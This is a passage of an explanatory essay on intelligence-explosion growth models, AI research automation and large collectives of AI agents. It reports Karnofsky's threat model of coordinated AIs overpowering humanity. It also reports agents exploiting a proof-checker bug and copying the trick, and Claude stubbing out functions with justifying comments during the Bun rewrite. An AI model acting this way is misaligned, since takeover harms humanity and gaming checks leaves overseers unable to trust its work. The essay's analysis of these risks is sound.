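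The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also uses all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, far more than any AI company employs.

If efficiency keeps improving at its current pace, Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to then grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

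### The growth model

Whether this workforce would speed up progress depends on how fast the work gets harder. Jones's equation, introduced earlier, makes the rate of progress depend on the number of researchers *L* and the level of technology *A*. Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research, *L* is the available computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

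d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)^λ*A*^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^λ*A*^(λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed, only the last factor changes. Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

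Economists often express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research. In this model, if the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at steady rates, technology doubles *r* times each time the number of researchers doubles, so economists can estimate *r* from history. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more than enough new researchers to make the next doubling at the same pace.

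Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β of *A* in the first equation. This exponent and the ratio usually differ, but both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before.

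| β | *r* | Ord's exponent | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 months | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 4 months | 10.2 months | 67 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient in all three cases. Even with *r* at 0.8, this takes less than six years. So progress can't accelerate when *r* is below 1, but AI software could still improve a great deal before progress became slow.

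### From *r* to five weeks

Chan and colleagues take the values for their estimate from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* in three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.

Each doubling of efficiency then raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to increase tenfold, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software is reducing the computing power needed to train a model. The total is

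4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as efficient, so the company can run 512 times as many AI researchers. But they work on much harder problems, so they make progress only a little more than ten times as fast.

If the formula continued to hold, all the remaining doublings together would take less than two months, and efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, which nobody expects to happen. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The estimate therefore depends on the limits allowing at least 500 times today's efficiency.

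The result also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about one doubling every nine months. With that starting pace, the same calculation gives almost three years instead of 17 months. This measure leaves out some kinds of progress, so the actual doubling time may be shorter.

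The estimate of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make research about 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and *r* is still about 1.39, β would be 0.72 and reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. With λ at 0.6, it would take about three years.

A λ of 1.40 also leads to an absurd result when the workforce grows suddenly. If a company went from thousands of human researchers to millions of equally good AI researchers, progress under the model would immediately become almost 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting from today's pace, as if the first millions of AI researchers added nothing. This makes their estimate cautious in one respect, but the calculation still goes far beyond the evidence. They acknowledge that economists have tested such models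 only on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not work for enormous numbers of researchers.

### How well anyone knows *r*

The 90% intervals for the three estimates of *r* are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central estimates suggest that progress would accelerate after full automation, but two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which it would slow down.

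The estimates may also be biased, because computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the past. Some improvements, such as the transformer, help much more when training uses a lot of computing power, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, *r* would be lower than estimated when the supply of computers is fixed.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field. If they drew the boundaries of the field too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress. This could bias *r* in either direction, depending on whether the number of people they missed grew faster or slower than the number they counted.

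The estimate also relies on two different meanings of "efficiency". The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model, but the estimates of *r* use the computing power needed to train one. More efficient training produces better models rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

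Other considerations point to a higher *r*. Most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after an AI's main training, such as better tools. And a more capable AI might make discoveries that no number of mediocre researchers could, so its value would rise faster than it does in the model. Chan and colleagues don't try to add up these biases, and doing so would probably require experiments inside the companies.

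### How short a round of improvement can get

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a better system can't help until it exists. Ord calls the time that one full round of improvement takes the "generation time", and he shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem says that *A* goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if

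Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite

Both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds fit into any given period, and since each adds a finite amount, the total gain is finite. If the second fails, the total never exceeds some fixed level, even after infinitely many rounds.

Suppose the first round takes 6 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, which add up to 12 months, so infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If *A* has no upper limit, it becomes infinite by the end of that year, even if every round adds only the same small amount. But if the rounds take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the *n*th taking 6/*n*, the total time grows without limit, and *A* stays finite at every date, however large the gains are.

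Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades, and developing a better way to train models may take months. A system can revise the software around it in seconds, but such changes would soon run out if nothing else improved. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth can settle into a steady exponential and later level off.

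That exponential could be very fast. If the rounds in the first example stopped getting shorter at one month and each doubled efficiency, software would become 4,096 times as efficient every year. Ord warns that AI could speed up research to a dangerous pace without changing the shape of the growth curve. If it made everything ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

His theorem therefore doesn't refute the five-week estimate, which requires only a finite acceleration, but generation time is still a problem for it. Once progress is ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about every two weeks. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. Efficiency would have to double about six times in three months, so if all progress came from newly trained models, each would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the last.

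A company could avoid some of this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training itself faster. Faster code for running models also helps, and it requires no new training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

### Whether computing power blocks the loop

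AI researchers would also need computers for their experiments. If a company has enough computing power for only 100 large experiments a month, a million extra researchers may help it choose better experiments, but they can't run more of them. How much they would speed up progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour. Below 1, each is of limited use without the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies once AI can fully replace human researchers and the supply of computers is fixed:

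- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when λ is larger than β, as in the model above.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's contribution is smaller, so λ has to be larger. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and labour accounts for half of the research input. The effective value is then 0.3, and β would have to be below 0.3.
- If σ is below 1, additional labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find over time, which would make β negative.

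Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last case fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate σ, they looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and computers from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests the companies could replace labour with computing power fairly easily. The estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1.

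But the largest models also grew enormously in this period, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can afford. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that companies could not do without them. This version's estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more research labour would be useless without more large experiments.

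So whether the same data imply that an explosion is possible or nearly impossible depends on which experiments matter. In the second case, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, and companies then want to train larger models.

The data are also poor. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and the wages are partly estimated from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had that ratio for only one company in one year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

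Companies might get around a shortage of computing power by learning more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many of them. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change their conditions, because it only raises the level at which experiments run out. To change the conditions, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions, but they consider the evidence on computing power mixed.

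### Feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model has two loops. In the first, each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

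The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strengths of consecutive links multiply, and the two loops add up. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

(algorithms → new algorithms) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → new algorithms) > 1

Suppose the first term is 0.3, and the two links of the second loop are 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so progress would slow down if nobody added people or computers. If AI became twice as useful for research, the last link would rise to 1.6 and the total to 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, so progress would accelerate. In the growth model above, the first term is 1 − β and the second loop contributes λ, so their sum is Ord's exponent.

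AI could meet this condition while doing only part of the research. Even AI that does all of it could fall short if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Each point has raised it by about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a gain of 15% makes it about 4 times as productive.

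They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to have been getting stronger. This conclusion is compatible with the doubling at Anthropic. Without self-sustaining feedback, AI can still make research faster, but progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding staff and computers.

The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which have the weaknesses discussed earlier. In a note about the paper, METR researchers who helped write it call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. To improve it, they would need to know how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies, how much the companies spend on staff and on each use of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Until the companies release this data, it is hard to say how far below the threshold they are, or even to be sure that they are below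 it.

Crossing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion either, because the links can weaken as progress continues. If good data run out, for example, acceleration may end after a short spurt. Ord similarly argues that measured returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion, but that what happens later depends on returns at levels nobody has reached.

### Thorstad's objections and a reply

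In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), written before most of these estimates existed, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

He gives four further reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find, as the falling productivity of chip research shows. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits. Large increases in computing power have also usually brought only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as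 intelligent.

Progress can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about twice as hard. Progress still accelerates because λ is 1.40, meaning that twice as many AI researchers get about 2.6 times as much done. Thorstad knows that defenders of the hypothesis include this difficulty in their models. He disagrees with them about its size, and the available estimates of *r* are too uncertain to rule out his view.

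Thorstad's argument from performance depends on how performance is measured. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. Ord observes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each constant gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Thorstad can correctly reply that neither scale measures the ability to design better AI, but this also makes his argument less relevant to a model based on the number of researchers rather than their intelligence.

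Thorstad's criticism of earlier arguments is more convincing. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he noted that Alan Turing had achieved much more in designing computers than an average person could. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the relationship holds through many rounds of improvement. He also points out that the effort behind Moore's law grew enormously, whereas Bostrom imagined computers doubling in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

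Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using a new mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning. Davidson co-wrote the 22-author report, so the two works are not independent.

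The distinction is useful because a limited speed-up could matter a great deal. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace for one year and then returned to normal, the world would gain about nine extra years of progress. That is far less than what Thorstad denies, and the claim needs much less evidence. But some of his objections still apply, since a bottleneck in training or experiments could keep research from ever reaching that pace.

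When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper online, a reader objected to treating copies of an AI as additional researchers, because copies are identical and lack the varied training and ideas of human colleagues. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining copies of a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas but could learn new things, and a company that hired ordinary applicants instead would have to accept weaker and weaker ones. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would be valuable, but thought a company of only Avas would share all her blind spots.

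Both points seem right, but they apply to different numbers of copies. The first few copies may be worth more than the next few applicants, while the ten-millionth may add very little. The estimate of 20 million researchers doesn't show at what point in between each additional copy starts to add less.

### What the model counts

Because *A* measures efficiency, the model describes how much AI labour a company can run. Ord calls rapid growth in this labour a "labour explosion", because the individual researcher need not become more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its intelligence, but he thinks nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. To get from explosive efficiency to explosive intelligence, Whitfill and Wu must further assume that intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute grows.

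The comparison with civilization requires more than a large amount of labour. The model assumes only that the copies can do AI research as well as people. It doesn't include an ability to do experimental biology or run a factory, and more copies wouldn't supply it. If labour were enough, AI would pass Genewein and colleagues' test before any explosion had begun, because twenty million researchers working for a year would do a hundred times as much work as the test's 20,000 experts do in ten years.

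Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter in the wider economy, which could improve much more slowly even if the narrow ones accelerated sharply. Ord suggests this could happen with work that is hard to score, because much of AI's recent progress has relied on rewards that a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at such work, so efficiency could rise explosively while AI remained worse than people in some fields.

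The model also doesn't show that humans would have nothing left to add. It assumes this for AI research, because full automation is one of its conditions. It has no term for what people contribute to any other field.

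## Large groups of AI agents compared with human organizations

The estimate of 20 million AI researchers covers one company and one kind of work. If each copy could do any job that a person can do from a computer, the copies might amount to a second civilization, even if none of them was more intelligent than a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks that if AI systems coordinated against humanity, they could overpower it without superhuman intelligence, by outnumbering people and gathering more resources.

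### From one training run to 300 million copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy then needs 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run a single copy for

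10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for one year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population. A copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, over four times as many as a full-time employee, so at human speed the copies would do the work of about 1.3 billion people.

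The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the computers used for it could run 300 million copies. If it took three months, the company must have four times as many computers, which could run 1.2 billion. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more efficiently, so their number might soon reach billions.

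He offered this as a simplified example for a system that arrives around 2036, and some of the assumptions now look different. Running costs, for instance, are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold each year, and they cite studies in which prices fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. If costs fell fourfold each year, the same money would buy 16 times as many copies after two years. That would turn 300 million copies into 4.8 billion, about the number of working-age people in the world.

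However, the computing power needed to run a copy is no longer fixed. Models now often do better when they reason for longer, so a company has to choose between many copies that reason briefly and fewer that reason at length. More advanced systems may also need much more computing power. Genewein and colleagues expect this to matter most in contests such as cyber-defence, where both sides want the strongest model available.

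Karnofsky also imagined a single system that could do more or less everything a remote worker does. Companies have instead released a series of models that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and already run them in large numbers. The first model that can do every remote job will join a large population of earlier ones.

Karnofsky argues that the outcome of a conflict would depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. He assumes that the AIs coordinate, and he thinks they could make up for having no bodies by recruiting human allies, renting servers and operating robots. So even his AI population would rely on people at first. His arithmetic is also a poor guide to what the copies could discover or build together, since a company with 1,000 times Google's staff would not necessarily achieve 1,000 times as much.

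### What a group of digital minds could do

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over people, all of which grow with more computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds |
| Faster thinking | Finishing a long chain of reasoning sooner, or following many at once |
| Larger working memory | Keeping far more material in mind than a person can |
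| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running |
| Exact copying | Starting new copies that have the original's memories as well as its skills |
| Shared learning | Passing on recorded experience, or averaging the changes that learning makes to each copy's weights |

Copying and shared learning matter most for organizations. A hospital that needs another heart surgeon has to find someone with more than a decade of training. A company with one good AI specialist could start a thousand copies with the same experience and stop them when the work ran out.

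AI agents don't yet share much of what they learn. The weights of today's models stay fixed after training, so an agent usually records what it learns on the job in notes, and other copies benefit only if they read them. Genewein and colleagues also caution that a system can't always learn to make good decisions from recordings of another system's decisions.

They think that a collective of human-level agents could become superintelligent by their definition even if no single agent did. The agents might form fully automated companies, or buy and sell services in markets. Central planning might also work better for AI agents than it does for people. Human organizations need layers of managers because a human chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive could.

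A group can also improve through specialization, which frees resources for further specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. In today's AI groups, though, the specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and the gains tend to come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open to what extent such similar agents can achieve more together than separately.

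Fast communication can also spread bad habits. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. However capable its members were, an AI collective would need something similar to the retractions and dismissals that scientific communities use to punish fraud.

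### Whether the society has to include people

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also treat institutions as central in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself to godlike intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, not from better brains. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let them coordinate for longer than any one person lived. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy.

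They expect AI to continue this sequence, with eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together in changing combinations. They doubt that "human scale" has a definite meaning, because human intelligence is already collective and has many dimensions. This is a good objection to calling a machine ten times as intelligent as a person, but a weaker objection to the expert-group test, which compares results on particular tasks.

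Even if intelligence is always social, the society need not include people. Evans and colleagues themselves describe an agent that meets a hard problem, makes copies of itself, gives them subtasks and combines their results. No step requires a person. They also expect most of the minds in the future society to be non-biological. Their reasons for keeping humans involved are mainly political. They argue that nobody should trust any concentration of intelligence to regulate itself, so people and AI systems should check one another. This argument doesn't show that an AI society would achieve less without people.

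A stronger argument would be that language models learned from what people wrote to one another, so a society of AI agents that stopped receiving new human ideas might stagnate. But agents can also learn from experiments and from one another's results, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games.

### Voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues support their view with an experiment that two of them helped conduct. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that write out a long train of thought before answering. They gave the same problems to ordinary models, including a close relative of each. Another AI model then judged how much each train of thought resembled a conversation, looking for features such as questions followed by answers and disagreement with an earlier idea.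 Questions followed by answers appeared in 35 percentage points more of DeepSeek-R1's responses than of its ordinary relative's, and changes of perspective in 21 points more, after adjusting for length.

To test whether this helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller model that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened the pattern while the model played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell only to 23.8%, so the model's normal performance evidently did not depend much on this one pattern.

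They also trained small models on the game, and conversational habits became more common even though the models were rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Models that had first practised on dialogues learned faster than models that had practised on monologues. In one family of models, the dialogue group scored about 38% after 40 training steps and the monologue group about 28%. In a second family, the scores were about 40% and 18% after 150 steps. In the first family, a model with no such practice eventually caught up.

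The experiment is limited by its reliance on an AI judge to identify most of the conversational behaviour, although the judge's ratings agreed fairly well with a human's on a small sample. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per problem, so the apparent debate may partly be careful checking. Evans and colleagues write that conversation "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. This claim is too strong, because the direct interventions used small models on simple tasks, and the evidence for hard problems is only a statistical association.

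The result is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion about people, because all the voices come from one model and no human takes part in the conversation. If this counts as a society, a society without people can already solve problems better than a single voice.

### When a group beats one agent

Separate agents have to use computation to communicate with each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four types of group in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each group the same tools, instructions and computing budget as the single agent. The results varied greatly between tasks.

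| Task | Type of group | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A coordinator directs the others | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents talk directly to one another | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four types | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent succeeded 30% of the time, an 80.8% gain would raise that rate to 54%, and a 70% loss would lower it to 9%.

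Agents can analyse different parts of a company's finances separately and then combine the results. In the planning game, each step depends on the earlier ones, so every agent needs to know what the others have done. The agents have to compress this knowledge into messages, which use computation that a single agent could spend on the plan.

Groups can also make errors worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that agents working without contact amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents also tended to worsen performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, a group may therefore stop being useful for today's tasks and become useful for harder ones. The researchers' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement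 of agents for 87% of the cases not used to build it.

Later papers also give reasons for caution about groups of agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that one agent with a library of skills can nearly match a group's performance with much less computation and delay. The approach stops working when the library grows too large, especially if the skills are easy to confuse. For agents that serve users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a group.

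An equal budget is a fair test for a company that wants to save money, but large organizations are useful mainly because they can put far more work into a problem than one person could. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem finished in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, a single agent would have needed about a century to do the same work. A large collective should be judged by how much each additional agent adds.

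*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares using a fixed computation budget for one stronger agent with using it for more agents. It assumes that, over a certain range, a single agent's performance rises with some power β of the computation it uses. For example, suppose the agents are estimating a number. If β is 0.5, four times the computation makes one agent's estimate twice as accurate, but if β is 0.1, the estimate becomes only about 15% more accurate. Averaging four agents' estimates also doubles the accuracy, but only if their errors are independent. In that case, when β is 0.1, the four agents are much more accurate than one agent using the same total computation.

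### A million copies with the same blind spot

Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, averaging *n* agents is only as good as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. When ρ is zero, a million agents count as a million. When it is 0.01 they count as about 100, and when it is 0.1 as about ten. Beyond that point, adding more copies achieves almost nothing.

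A majority vote helps less when the voters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 researchers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that copies of a model all answer the same 60% of questions correctly and get the rest wrong. The majority will be right only 60% of the time, even if a million copies vote.

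Some mistakes differ between copies because they come from chance or from what an agent has in its notes, and another copy may catch these. But a mistake that comes from training is likely to be in every copy, and giving the copies different roles can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Different models can also share blind spots. For example, the trick that beat the Go program KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

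Shared blind spots do less damage when one success is enough and a computer can recognize it, as when it checks many proofs to find a correct one. In Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems, repeated attempts helped GPT-6 Astra with some conjectures, but most stayed unsolved. More attempts might have solved some of these, but others may have needed an idea the model was very unlikely to produce, however often it tried.

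Human researchers share textbooks, fashions and mistakes too, so a million of them also contribute less than a million independent minds would. But they have had different teachers and experiences, and they can advance their careers by proving one another wrong. An AI collective could imitate some of this variety if its builders trained agents differently and let them pursue separate lines of research, but that would give up some of the savings from copying a single model.

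### The port of Bun

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. The Zig code was 535,496 lines long, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

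He used about 50 automated workflows, each repeating a cycle of work and review. One copy of Claude translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once and wrote as many as 1,300 lines a minute. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, but none of it worked. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and went through the tests that still failed.

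The work suited a group because agents could translate many of the 1,448 files at once and use the compiler and tests to find errors. The reviewers were copies of the same model, but they saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner had told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that code that had compiled without errors would release the same memory twice. So a copy can find another copy's mistakes if it starts from different information.

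Some problems affected the group as a whole. Early on, the agents ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner had to notice this himself. He then gave the reviewers a one-sentence instruction to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem was gone within a few hours.

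People had supplied much more than supervision. The old program defined what the new one should do in almost every situation. Bun's tests contained about a million checks, and they also worked for the Rust version because they were written in TypeScript. Other people had created Rust and its compiler. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Sumner also decided to keep Bun's design and translate everything at once.

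The result seems good enough for everyday use. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the new version was already running on millions of devices. Sumner estimated that the agents had done the work of a small engineering team more than 30 times as fast. If he had wanted a new program, the agents would have had no original to translate, and someone would first have had to decide what the program should do and how to test it.

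## Whether gains in AI capability have been sudden or gradual

AI agents translated Bun in 11 days and finished the Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days. The ability behind such results may have grown steadily for years, even though the results look sudden. Whether progress is continuous, how fast it is and whether it can be predicted are separate questions.

Chess programs improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) found that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating was never ten years or more ahead of its earlier trend. Programs overtook the human world champion during that period without a jump of that size.

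Continuous progress can be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is about as high as its neighbours. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the five-week estimate, earlier predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

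Some jumps are predictable. In August 1957, the first intercontinental missile cut the time a weapon needed to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to beat every plane by a wide margin. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast the jump.

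### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Some people think that AI progress must become unpredictable once AI is more intelligent than humans. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that nobody could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of superhuman intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded".

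*Vingean uncertainty* argues from the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore couldn't build a machine that played better than they did and also know all its moves in advance. But they still knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident about the result than about any single move.

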